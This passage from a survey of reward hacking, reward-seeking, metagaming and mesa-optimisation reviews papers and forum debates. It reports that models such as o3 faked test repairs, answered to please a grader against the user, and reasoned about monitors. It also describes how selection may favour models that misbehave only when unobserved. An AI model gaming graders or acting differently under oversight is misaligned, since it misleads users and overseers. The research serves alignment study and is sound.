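In words, π scores higher than π′ under the proxy but lower under the true reward. If no such pair exists, a change of policy that increases the proxy never decreases the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room equally, so the true reward is 1 per clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic gives 1 for cleaning just the attic and 0 for cleaning just the other two rooms, while the true rewards are 1 and 2, so this proxy is hackable. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is safe, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. It sometimes gives a better policy and a worse one the same reward, but it never ranks the worse one higher.

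That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the attic and the kitchen, which earns 1 from the proxy and 2 from the true reward. Another always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom half the time, which earns an average of 1.5 from each. The worse policy now scores higher on the proxy. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The result also holds for the set of policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

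Language models also sample their outputs from a probability distribution, so by this standard almost any practical test suite is hackable. But the definition concerns whether hacking is possible, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to any. They also call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts pairs of policies that no training run is likely to reach. For example, a dishwashing robot has a hackable reward if its proxy gives no credit for solving climate change, but the robot is very unlikely to learn how to do that while training to wash dishes.

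*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, defines reward hacking by the result of training instead. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy with a *lower* true reward than the base policy had. Suppose the coding agent could repair 60 programs out of 100 before training. Afterwards it gets 90 past the tests, having repaired 65 and faked 25. This is not reward hacking by Laidlaw's definition, because 65 is more than 60. It would be reward hacking if the agent had repaired 50 and faked 40. METR, which counts individual runs, would presumably report the faked repairs in both cases.

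### Reward-seeking

Neither formal definition depends on what the policy knows. An agent that skips tests out of habit and one that has worked out how the grader treats skipped tests could submit identical code and get identical scores.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper behind the OpenAI and Apollo post, counts a model as more reward-seeking the more its behaviour depends on an internal representation of the grader and on beliefs about what that grader rewards. "Grader" here includes a reward model in training, the scoring of an evaluation, and a monitor used after release. Earlier writers mostly reserved the term for reward in training. Reward-seeking can also vary with the setting. A model might follow simple rules about pleasing users in ordinary conversation, yet reason about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training.

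The definition doesn't specify why the model seeks the grader's approval. The model might value approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval to avoid retraining that could change some other goal it has. In either case, while a grader is present, the model acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

To detect reward-seeking, researchers have to ask what the agent *would* do if it held different beliefs about the grader. Suppose the coding agent comes to believe that the grader now counts skipped tests as failures. A reward-seeking agent would stop skipping tests, while an agent that skips them out of habit would continue. Højmark and colleagues test models in roughly this way, by training copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs about the grader. Their post also gives a simpler example from late in o3's training. A user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in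 the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

Written reasoning like this is useful evidence, but a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down. A model can also know that the user would object without being reward-seeking. When METR showed o3 its plan for cheating on the graphics-chip task and asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" all ten times. On a different task, asking o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. These results rule out simple misunderstanding as an explanation for the cheating, at least on those tasks, but they do not show that o3 cheated because of anything it believed about a grader. A strong habit could persist even when a model is told not to cheat and can say that cheating is wrong.

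Reward-seeking can also occur without reward hacking. If the tests are thorough, an agent that cares only about passing them may conclude that the surest way to pass is to repair the program properly. Its work would look the same as that of an agent trying to help the user. The difference in motive would matter later, on a task with weak tests or none.

Højmark and colleagues therefore say that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other. This is consistent with the longer paper, which counts reward hacking as a form of reward-seeking only when a model understands its situation and deliberately exploits the scoring, and so excludes the boat. The longer paper acknowledges that the boundary is not sharp, because models can understand their situation to different degrees and may not represent "grader" or "reward" the way people do.

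### Metagaming

Tabletop players metagame when they use knowledge from outside the game to decide what to do inside it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it is working in. For example, a prompt told one model not to use code for its calculations. The model considered using code anyway, reasoned that a monitor would see it run, and decided to obey.

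The coding agent would be metagaming if it began to wonder whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work, even though its instructions didn't mention any. Reasoning can be wrong and still count as metagaming. For example, a model may realise that it is being tested for safety but guess wrongly which answer the test rewards.

Metagaming is a kind of reasoning, whereas reward-seeking describes how behaviour depends on beliefs, and each can occur alone. An agent that thinks about hidden tests but still does what the user asked is metagaming without reward-seeking. If the prompt explains the scoring and the agent follows it against the user's wishes, the agent is reward-seeking but has not had to reason about anything outside the scenario.

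Metagaming also differs from reward hacking. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming became more common during part of o3's capability training, before any safety training, while the rate of successful reward hacking they observed in the training environments stayed very low. Some hacks may have gone undetected, but a model can evidently reason more about its graders without a matching rise in detected cheating.

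### Selection by pass rate

The outer loop is in the company's procedures, so evidence of it would come from records of which training runs people compared, which score they used and which agents they kept. Even a close examination of a single agent would not reveal which other agents the company had discarded.

An outer loop can run without any reward hacking or reward-seeking, as when the company trains ten honest agents at ten learning rates and keeps the best. But it can favour reward hacking when the agents differ in how they obtain their scores. Suppose agent A repairs 70 programs out of 100 and fakes none, while agent B, from a different training set-up, repairs 62 and gets another 16 to pass by skipping tests. Their pass rates are 70 and 78, so the company keeps B. The two agents are the kind of pair Skalse's definition describes, with the pass rate as the proxy and the number of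 real repairs as the true reward. The company's choice favours B's habit even if B picked it up by accident.

To separate the outer loop's effect from that of ordinary training, suppose the training reward counts a skipped test as a failure, while the report managers use to compare agents counts it as a pass. Ordinary training then discourages skipping in both agents. If B still skips some tests when training stops, the comparison favours B for skipping them. An engineer who checked only the training reward would find nothing wrong with that reward.

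Suppose the managers learn about the skipping and discard every agent that does it during an evaluation. Honest agents survive, and so does any agent that would skip tests but holds back because it expects the check. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that developers turn misbehaviour they catch after release into new evaluations, and then work to improve their models' scores on them. They suggest this may go on selecting for models that misbehave only when no one is watching, but they did not measure it. An agent that held back in order to survive the selection itself would belong to the wider family of *fitness-seeking* policies, which includes reward-seekers.

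METR similarly warns that if inner-loop training penalises the hacks a monitor detects, it also favours hacks the monitor misses. METR suggests fixing the flaw in the scoring function instead, so that the hack no longer raises the score.

Behaviour can also pass from one training run to another without anyone choosing it. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) retells OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. A reward model that OpenAI built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned mischievous creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI used some of their outputs to train new models. As in an outer loop, the results of one run changed the next, but on Rogero's account no process compared whole runs and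 picked the ones with more goblins. The reward model and the reused data are enough to explain the behaviour.

### The dispute over the words

Many writers use "reward hacking" for all bad behaviour that scores well. Rogero applies it even where there is no reinforcement learning, such as to an image classifier meant to detect pneumonia that instead learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists specification gaming, reward tampering and goal misgeneralisation as synonyms or close relatives. Goal misgeneralisation fits that list poorly, because in the usual cases the reward is correct and the policy still learns the wrong goal from it.

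In a 2025 short post in *steve2152's Shortform*, Steven Byrnes objected to calling o3's lying and cheating "reward hacking". He defines reward hacking as getting a high reward in reinforcement learning by a strategy that whoever set up the reward did not want. The examples people were sharing came from ordinary use of o3, where there is no reward to get. He granted that o3 might have learned to cheat because cheating earned reward in training. But OpenAI could also have used training tasks that were impossible to cheat on, and the pressure to succeed on them might have made o3 ruthless in general. Calling the result "reward hacking" assumes the first explanation without arguing for it.

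Another commenter, Zach Stein-Perlman, replied with a statement from Anthropic, which said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to write code that fitted only the given tests because of reward hacking during training. Byrnes became more sympathetic to the claim that reward hacking in training *causes* cheating later. He still thought a customer would be wrong to say that o3 "reward-hacked" by editing some tests.

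Rauno Arike suggested in the same discussion that the customer's case could be covered by *specification gaming*, which means satisfying the literal statement of an objective, whether from a reward function or a prompt, without achieving what its author intended. Byrnes answered with a customer who writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat." If o3 then deletes the tests, it has not satisfied even the literal instruction. Arike agreed that this was simply a failure to follow instructions, not specification gaming. Arike wrote that deleting the tests would be specification gaming if the customer had asked o3 to rewrite the code and get all the tests to pass, and that adding "Don't cheat" to that request would make it a corner case.

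*Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) draws a different distinction. *Misspecified-reward exploitation* happens when training reinforces behaviour that scores highly on the training reward but that the developers would have preferred not to reward. *Task gaming* happens when a model cheats on a task given in a prompt, such as by overwriting the tests. A reader can identify task gaming from a transcript alone, but needs to know the training reward and what the developers wanted to diagnose misspecified-reward exploitation. The post recommends keeping "reward hacking" for misspecified-reward exploitation.

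Reward hacking by the model and outer-loop optimisation of a flawed reward can each occur without the other. A reward model that overrates flattery can produce a flattering chatbot that never cheats on a task. Conversely, the post cites experiments in which models learned to game tasks from training on documents about reward hacking, or from training with perfect outcome labels. The distinction matters in practice because closing loopholes in training tasks should help if the loopholes taught the model to cheat, but may do little if the model cheats because it has become too eager to appear successful.

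The post concedes that the two nearly merge for a reward-seeker, a model that treats high reward as the task, but its author knew of no observed case at the time. Højmark and colleagues have since reported that checkpoints of o3 often side with the grader over users and developers. However, they measured the degree of this tendency in particular settings, not whether a model is entirely a reward-seeker.

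METR says in a footnote that it follows the common practice of using "reward hacking" for any way models cheat on tasks. It also makes Byrnes's point that a model receives no reward for its scores on METR's evaluations. METR takes the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training and carried the behaviour over to similar tasks. That is plausible, but METR did not observe o3's training, and other explanations would fit the same transcripts. *COBALT* (2026) instead qualifies the term, using "in-context reward hacking" for a model that abandons correct code to satisfy faulty tests while its weights stay fixed. NIST, the US standards agency, uses "reward hacking" for training and "cheating" for evaluations.

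The table applies four of these usages to the same cases.

| Case | Reward hacking (Byrnes) | Specification gaming (Arike) | Task gaming | Reward hacking (METR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A boat circles for power-ups during training | Yes | Yes | No, since nobody gave it a task in words | Yes |
| A chatbot flatters users because its reward model overrates flattery | Yes, if the developers did not want it | Yes, on the same condition | No | Unclear |
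| An agent rewrites the scoring program in an evaluation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A user writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat" and the agent deletes the tests | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A company selects an agent that skips tests, though its training reward discouraged skipping | Unclear | Yes, if the prompt asked it to make the tests pass | Yes | Yes |

Byrnes's usage makes it easy to state a causal claim, such as "reward hacking in training led this model to cheat". However, outsiders cannot tell whether most cheating counts as reward hacking in this sense, because only the developer knows what the reward was. METR's usage lets an evaluator report the cheating they observe as reward hacking, but makes the same causal claim hard to state without sounding circular. "Task gaming" avoids both problems for coding agents, but does not cover the boat or the flatterer.

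The last row is hard to classify under Byrnes's definition, which mentions only reward in reinforcement learning. But he accepts older examples from evolutionary search, where there is no reward but an objective does score the result highly. By that reasoning, a score used to select among trained agents should also count. None of the four usages distinguishes behaviour favoured by the inner loop from behaviour favoured by the outer loop, so a writer has to state which loop favoured it. From here on, "reward hacking" has its broad meaning, and "reward hacking in training" refers to cases where the training reward reinforced the behaviour.

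## The view that training can produce an optimiser with its own goal

A training algorithm scores what a policy does, regardless of what goal the policy has, if any. Hubinger and colleagues based their argument that training can produce misaligned mesa-optimisers on this fact. If a trained policy searches among options by an internal criterion, training can preserve any criterion that leads to high-scoring outputs, including many the designers would never have chosen.

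They write the relationship as one optimisation inside another:

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\bigr], \qquad \text{where} \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\bigr]$$

Here O_base is the base objective and O_mesa is the mesa-objective that the weights θ encode. The right-hand formula makes the idealised assumption that the policy always finds the behaviour that scores best on O_mesa. In the left-hand formula, the base optimiser picks weights by how well the resulting behaviour scores on O_base. The mesa-objective affects that choice only through behaviour, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour throughout training get the same score.

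### The red-door maze

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes. The base objective gives a score of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. One policy might plan routes to doors and another to red things. Each would score 1,000 over 1,000 training mazes, so gradient descent could not improve either.

Now the designers paint the doors blue and put some red objects in the mazes. The door-seeker still scores 1 in every maze, while the red-seeker walks just as skilfully to a red object and scores 0.

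The door-seeker is *robustly aligned*, meaning its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across different ranges of situations. The red-seeker is *pseudo-aligned* because its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but differs from it in some situations the agent could meet later. The red-seeker is a failure of inner alignment, since the base objective rewarded the right thing. If the designers had wanted the agent to leave the building but the reward also counted cupboard doors, even a perfect door-seeker would not do what they wanted, and the failure would be one of outer alignment.

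Mazes with blue doors would have exposed the red-seeker, but extra information does not always help. In another of Hubinger's examples, the base objective rewards light from a lamp. Pressing a button turns the lamp on ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward arrives with the light, so its timing indicates that the light is being rewarded. But an agent that seeks button presses and an agent that seeks light will both press the button as often as they can, and so score the same.

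Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their example is a system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers want its best guess about whether the sun was shining, but have no record of sunshine to check the answer against. One possible system reports what it believes, while another reports whatever its evaluators would judge to be true. If every evaluation in training is correct, both can get perfect feedback. Friedl and colleagues show that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so it leaves open how often training would go wrong.

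Hubinger and colleagues expect most high-scoring mesa-optimisers to be pseudo-aligned, because many wrong goals fit the training data for every right one. The number of such goals is weak evidence by itself, since training may be more likely to find some goals than others. A lot depends on *inductive bias*, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

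They expect this bias to favour *proxies*, goals that correlate with the base objective in training but differ from it. A proxy is often easier to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing its toe without that calculation. A proxy can also take less information to store, and fewer parts of the network have to work before it becomes useful. A policy might therefore become good at pursuing proxies first and move closer to the base objective later, if at all.

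A robot that learned to clean floors could have any of several such goals. If it sought to sweep dusty floors as often as possible, it would clean well until it found that it could scatter the dust and sweep again. If it sought to fill its vacuum cleaner, it might vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. If it sought to reduce the amount of matter in existence, it might clean only because it mistakenly believed that vacuuming destroys dirt, and it would stop when it learned otherwise.

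### When training would favour a search

This matters only if training produces policies that search. Hubinger and colleagues think this is more likely on some tasks than others. Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, but not chess. The best chess programs in 2019 searched through possible moves during play, although people had written that search by hand.

Variety in the task makes a search more valuable. Suppose a task has N variants, each of which requires completely different behaviour. Training has a budget of P bits, where spending one bit halves the set of policies still in the running. It costs f(x) bits of that budget to build a policy that can do x bits of searching by itself, and the rest of the budget has to cover all N variants. The total for each variant is then

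$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

If P = 10,000 and, for simplicity, f(x) = x², then with 10 variants the best policy does 5 bits of searching, which raises the total only from 1,000 bits to 1,002.5. With 100 variants it does 50 bits of searching, and the total rises from 100 to 125. With 200 variants the whole budget should go into building the search, which doubles the total from 50 to 100. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The assumption that the variants have nothing in common matters most, since a rule of thumb that worked across many of them would reduce the advantage of searching.

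A bias towards simple algorithms also makes training more likely to produce an optimiser. Storing the list of turns that solves one very long maze may take more information than storing a general method for finding routes, so training could produce a route-finder even if it only ever used that maze. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of their argument, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues count limited model size as a bias of this kind, because a small network has no room for a long list of special cases. But a small network may not have room for a search algorithm either, and they also expect networks that can express a wider range of algorithms to be more likely to become mesa-optimisers. Memory should also make mesa-optimisers more likely, as should tasks that involve predicting people, who often behave as optimisers.

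Other conditions make a network less likely to learn to search. Searching takes time, so a penalty on running time favours rules of thumb that training has worked out in advance. If a mesa-optimiser did arise, though, the same penalty would make its goal more likely to be a proxy that is quick to compute. Designers can restrict the task, or build in a search so that the network doesn't need to learn one. Gradient descent may also fail to find a search algorithm, because it improves a network in small steps and an incomplete search algorithm may be no use.

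An outer loop could add its own pressure towards learned optimisers. Natural selection acts on DNA, which describes a brain only indirectly, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this "information funnel" favours compact solutions such as search. Gradient descent has no such funnel because it sets each weight directly, but an outer loop that learns a single procedure for designing networks might have one.

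Hubinger and colleagues proposed these conditions on theoretical grounds and did not test them experimentally, because they expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Their theory does not settle whether trained networks contain such searches, which is an empirical question.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Researchers can test for the red-seeker's kind of failure without finding a search process inside the network. In this failure, called *goal misgeneralisation*, a policy remains competent in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

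Their best-known test used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

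Success rates alone can hide this failure. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco's formal definition of goal misgeneralisation requires low reward in the new situation, but, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, it never specifies what counts as low, which makes results like these hard to classify.

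Langosco and colleagues found agents following other proxies in mazes. A mouse that always found cheese in the upper right corner during training kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent trained to reach a yellow line then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. That choice can't fairly be called a mistake, because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could never use.

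One result complicates the idea that a trained system has a single learned goal. The training method used a second network, called the critic, to predict future reward and guide changes to the policy. In CoinRun, the critic predicted the most reward just before the end wall, where the coin used to be. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the policy ran through it in all 114 cases. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall and the policy to move right, but neither had learned to value the coin.

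*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Its definition also requires that the policy still be capable of the intended task, or able to learn it quickly. In one experiment, an agent earned points for collecting apples and lost points when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned no points. The agent trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem.

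Shah and colleagues also gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns and then calculated an expression. When asked to evaluate "6 + 2", Gopher first asked "What's 6?" In another experiment, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong order, the agent scored much worse than a random policy. It kept following the bot even though it received its own negative rewards as an input.

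These experiments show that a correct reward does not guarantee the intended behaviour in new situations, but not that any policy was a mesa-optimiser. Langosco and colleagues write that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimisation. A habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would explain the CoinRun result without any search. Hubinger and colleagues had already distinguished the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, which an observer infers from what a policy does. The experiments measure only the behavioural objective. They also provide little evidence about how often the failure occurs, since the researchers designed most of the examples to produce it.

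*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that searches for plans using a model of its surroundings and a learned estimate of reward. A better model of its surroundings would make the policy more competent, but if the reward estimate is biased, the policy would also pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

### Newer experiments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the moved coin to explain goal misgeneralisation, but research since the coin experiment has identified more precisely when misgeneralisation occurs. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the training data has to distinguish the right goal from the proxy.

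Suppose that one training maze in a hundred has a blue door and a red object. The door-seeker averages 1 and the red-seeker 0.99. If training stops once a policy is within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can stop at the red-seeker. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that a policy that fully pursues the proxy can pass when the share of training levels that separate the goals is no larger than the tolerated shortfall.

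Their alternative adds an adversary, a second process that chooses the training levels where the policy's *regret*, its shortfall from the best possible score, is largest. For the red-seeker, the adversary would choose only blue-door mazes, where its regret is 1. The adversary counts as an outer loop because it evaluates a partly trained policy and changes what the policy trains on next. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy that keeps its worst-case regret small will do nearly as well as possible on the true goal in any mix of levels.

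They tested this with small simulated mazes. Under ordinary training, the mouse misgeneralised in two of the three environments until about 10% of levels separated the goals, while 1% was enough in the third. In the mazes where the cheese was usually in the corner, every version of the adversary prevented the failure at 1%. The strongest version, which calculated the best possible score exactly, worked in all three environments at every share tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000. In the keys-and-chests environment, however, the most flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible score from experience. The method also requires levels that separate the goals and a reward that is correct in those levels, and the designers may lack either.

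Language models are harder to test in this way because nobody can list the situations they will meet. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) measured how training one trait changes others, for 24 traits in three models. Training on 50 examples of cooperative behaviour increased the models' willingness to comply with harmful requests by 0.84 on a standardised scale and their punitiveness by 0.62. Across all traits and methods, the typical effect on other traits was about a quarter of the effect on the intended one.

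Hunter and colleagues could only partly predict these side effects. For this kind of fine-tuning, results from the other models had a correlation of 0.71 with the measured effects, while the best forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of about 0.35. The researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, and a trait such as punitiveness is not necessarily a goal. Still, the side effects make it harder to assume that a model trained towards one good trait has learned only that trait.

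*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also places *emergent misalignment* in this line of research. In emergent misalignment, a model misbehaves widely after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. This is only loosely similar to CoinRun, where the reward was correct, because here the training examples are already bad.

### Reinforcement learning without visible rewards

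In *What is inner alignment?*, Leike restates the problem in terms that machine learning researchers already use. He starts with RL², in which a policy plays several episodes of each new task and keeps its memory between them. He then removes the reward from what the policy observes. The training algorithm still adds up the rewards at the end and uses them to update the weights, but the policy has to judge how well it is doing from other observations while it plays.

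In Leike's example the tasks are bandit problems, where each arm returns a list of numbers o instead of a payout. The hidden reward is r = f(o), and f is the same for every problem. To choose well among the arms of a new bandit, the policy has to learn an approximation of f. The policy is inwardly misaligned if its approximation differs from the desired reward function on the tasks it gets after training.

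The red door example can be restated with two numbers. Suppose each arm returns a pair o = (o₁, o₂) and the reward is o₁. If the two numbers are always equal in training, the policy may learn to judge arms by o₂. If it does, and it later has to choose between an arm that returns (1, 0) and one that returns (0, 1), it will choose the second and earn no reward.

Leike concludes, optimistically, that inner alignment reduces to problems that outer alignment has to solve anyway. He argues that developers can retrain the policy on the new tasks if they have a reward function they trust there. For that they need a reliable way to evaluate what the policy does, which outer alignment already requires. They also need to detect when the tasks have changed and, where mistakes would be serious, to keep the policy away from dangerous situations until they have retrained it.

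The CoinRun result gives this some support, since training on a few levels with the coin elsewhere and a correct reward mostly fixed the agent. But the problems that inner alignment reduces to are unsolved. For questions like Friedl's about sunshine, the developers may have no trustworthy evaluation to retrain with. A policy can also cause the change in its tasks, as in Leike's example of a game-playing model whose toxic language drives away some users and leaves others who prefer different games. And retraining corrects only the errors that show up, so it would not correct a *deceptively aligned* policy, one that behaves well in training to protect a different goal.

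### Whether the two objectives can agree at all

A more radical objection is that robust alignment is impossible by definition. A base objective scores whole policies, while a mesa-objective scores the options that one policy considers. The two functions take different kinds of input, so on this view it makes no sense to say that they agree or that training brings them closer together.

The formula at the start of this section avoids the difficulty by letting both objectives score policies, but a real mesa-optimiser would compare routes or moves. Suppose that in situation x it picks the option z with the highest value of m(z, x), and that g turns this option into an action. Suppose also that the base objective is an average over situations of a score u for each action:

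$$B(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[u(x, \pi(x))\bigr]$$

The objectives then agree on a set of situations if, in each one, g(z) is among the actions with the highest score under u. Some form of g must exist, or the policy's search would not affect its actions. In the maze, m is 1 for a route that ends at a door, and B is the average of m over all mazes. The two functions take different inputs, but a policy that maximises m in every maze also maximises B.

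So the objection fails for the red-door maze, and for any base objective that averages scores for separate actions. It has more force when the base objective depends on anything else. Training often penalises large weights, for example, which belong to the network rather than to any route through a maze. An outer loop may also score how quickly a policy learned, or whether it beat its rivals. In these cases one can still ask whether pursuing the mesa-objective leads to a high base score, but not whether the two objectives rank the same options in the same way. Any claim of robust alignment also has to specify the situations it covers, which Hubinger and colleagues leave open. Critics who deny that reward is a goal at all raise a deeper problem.

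### The evolution analogy

People are the standard example of optimisers with goals of their own. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms by inclusive genetic fitness, roughly how well they and their relatives pass on their genes. It produced human brains, which plan and search. But people mostly care about food, company, comfort and sex, which correlated with fitness in their ancestors' environments, and many now choose to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues treat natural selection as a base optimiser and brains as mesa-optimisers, though they say in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

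*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* supports the analogy with a thought experiment. Someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. A person who valued genetic fitness above all else should be delighted by the offer, but few people would be.

Other writers dispute that evolution had fitness as its objective. According to *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, it is technically incorrect to say that evolution optimised humans for fitness. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that selection spreads traits, not copies of DNA, and notes that organisms don't pack their cells with spare genomes even though this would hardly burden many animals. In the comments on the first piece, one reader grants that people still have roughly the drives that selection favoured, but replies that the argument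 from evolution never required anything else. That seems right, since the red-seeker also keeps the habit that training favoured and fails when the red thing isn't a door.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a more damaging objection. Pope is mainly disputing the prediction of a sudden jump in AI capabilities, but the objection also applies to goals. Animals go through billions of learning steps in a lifetime, and what they learned is lost when they die. Differences in reproduction then slightly change the mix of inherited traits. Natural selection therefore shapes how brains learn and what they find rewarding, while each animal's experience determines the contents of its mind. Gradient descent changes the contents of a network directly, many times over. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope adds that early humans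 had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have rewarded them for caring about it, whereas AI models learn about human values during training.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that if a difference in mechanism is enough to dismiss one historical case, it would dismiss most arguments from past cases. Pope replied in the comments that two situations can look alike but have entirely different causes, in which case one provides no evidence about the other. Pope's argument is the stronger one for ordinary training. Evolution can illustrate how an optimiser might acquire a goal of its own, but it gives no estimate of how often gradient descent would produce such an optimiser. The red-door argument doesn't depend on the comparison with evolution.

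In Pope's description, natural selection is an outer loop and learning during a lifetime is the inner one, so the analogy fits meta-optimisation better than it fits gradient descent. An outer loop may do best by its own measure when it gives a limited learner a different reward, as in Singh, Lewis and Barto's search for a reward function. One speaker in *Are humans misaligned with evolution* makes a similar point about genes, which have copied themselves very successfully without making people care about genetic fitness. This works as long as pursuing the reward also raises the outer measure. Contraception broke that link for humans, and a change of environment could break it for a policy whose reward an outer loop had chosen.

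## The view that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal

Hubinger and colleagues treat the base objective as a goal that a trained policy may or may not share. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that this is the wrong way to think about reward. In his account, reward is a number the training algorithm uses to decide how far to change the policy after each experience. Reward makes some behaviour more likely, but the policy may never represent the number.

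In the essay, Turner predicts that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, will not come to value their reward signal "intrinsically and primarily". He also thinks that a reward function only sets a schedule for strengthening behaviour. In his view, most practitioners read it as a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are, as if a reward of 1 for binning a can measured how good it is for the can to be in the bin. He could be right about what a reward function does and still wrong in his prediction, since such a schedule might produce an agent that cares about reward.

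### What reward does in a policy-gradient update

Policy-gradient algorithms, such as REINFORCE and PPO, change a policy's weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here, s is the situation, a is the action the policy took, and R is the reward that followed. The gradient is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely in that situation. A larger reward moves them further, and a reward of zero leaves them unchanged.

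Suppose a robot sees a can on the floor and can either pick it up or leave it. Its policy has a single weight θ, and it picks up the can with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta}}$$

The gradient of the log-probability is then 1 − p for picking up the can and −p for leaving it. Let the learning rate α be 1, and the reward be 1 for picking up the can and 0 for leaving it. At θ = 0, the robot picks up the can half the time. The first time it does so, θ rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5, to 0.5, and p rises to 0.62. The second time, θ rises by another 0.38, to 0.88, and p rises to 0.71. When the robot leaves the can, θ doesn't change because the reward is 0.

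The reward appears in the update only as a multiplier, next to the learning rate. A reward of 2 with a learning rate of 1 has the same effect as a reward of 1 with a learning rate of 2, and the learning rate is clearly not the robot's goal. The robot also stores only θ, so it has nowhere to keep a prediction of reward. If the engineers stop training and say they now prefer cans on the floor, the robot will still pick them up 71% of the time. If they resume training with the rewards reversed, the policy will not change until the robot happens to leave a can, and then p drops to 0.54.

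Still, the average update is α p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂), where R₁ is the reward for picking up the can and R₂ the reward for leaving it. This is α times the slope of the expected reward, so the algorithm does move towards higher reward, as the textbooks say. One reader of Turner's essay disliked its title for implying a single target, and suggested asking separately what the *algorithm* and the *policy* optimise. In this example only the algorithm optimises anything, because the policy runs no search.

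A large network has many more weights than one and could learn to represent reward, but the update rule neither requires nor prevents this. Turner first wrote that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. He corrected this in November 2022 because it is not true of policy gradients in general, where the formula refers to the probability of an action and not to the computation that produced it. The corrected essay says that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

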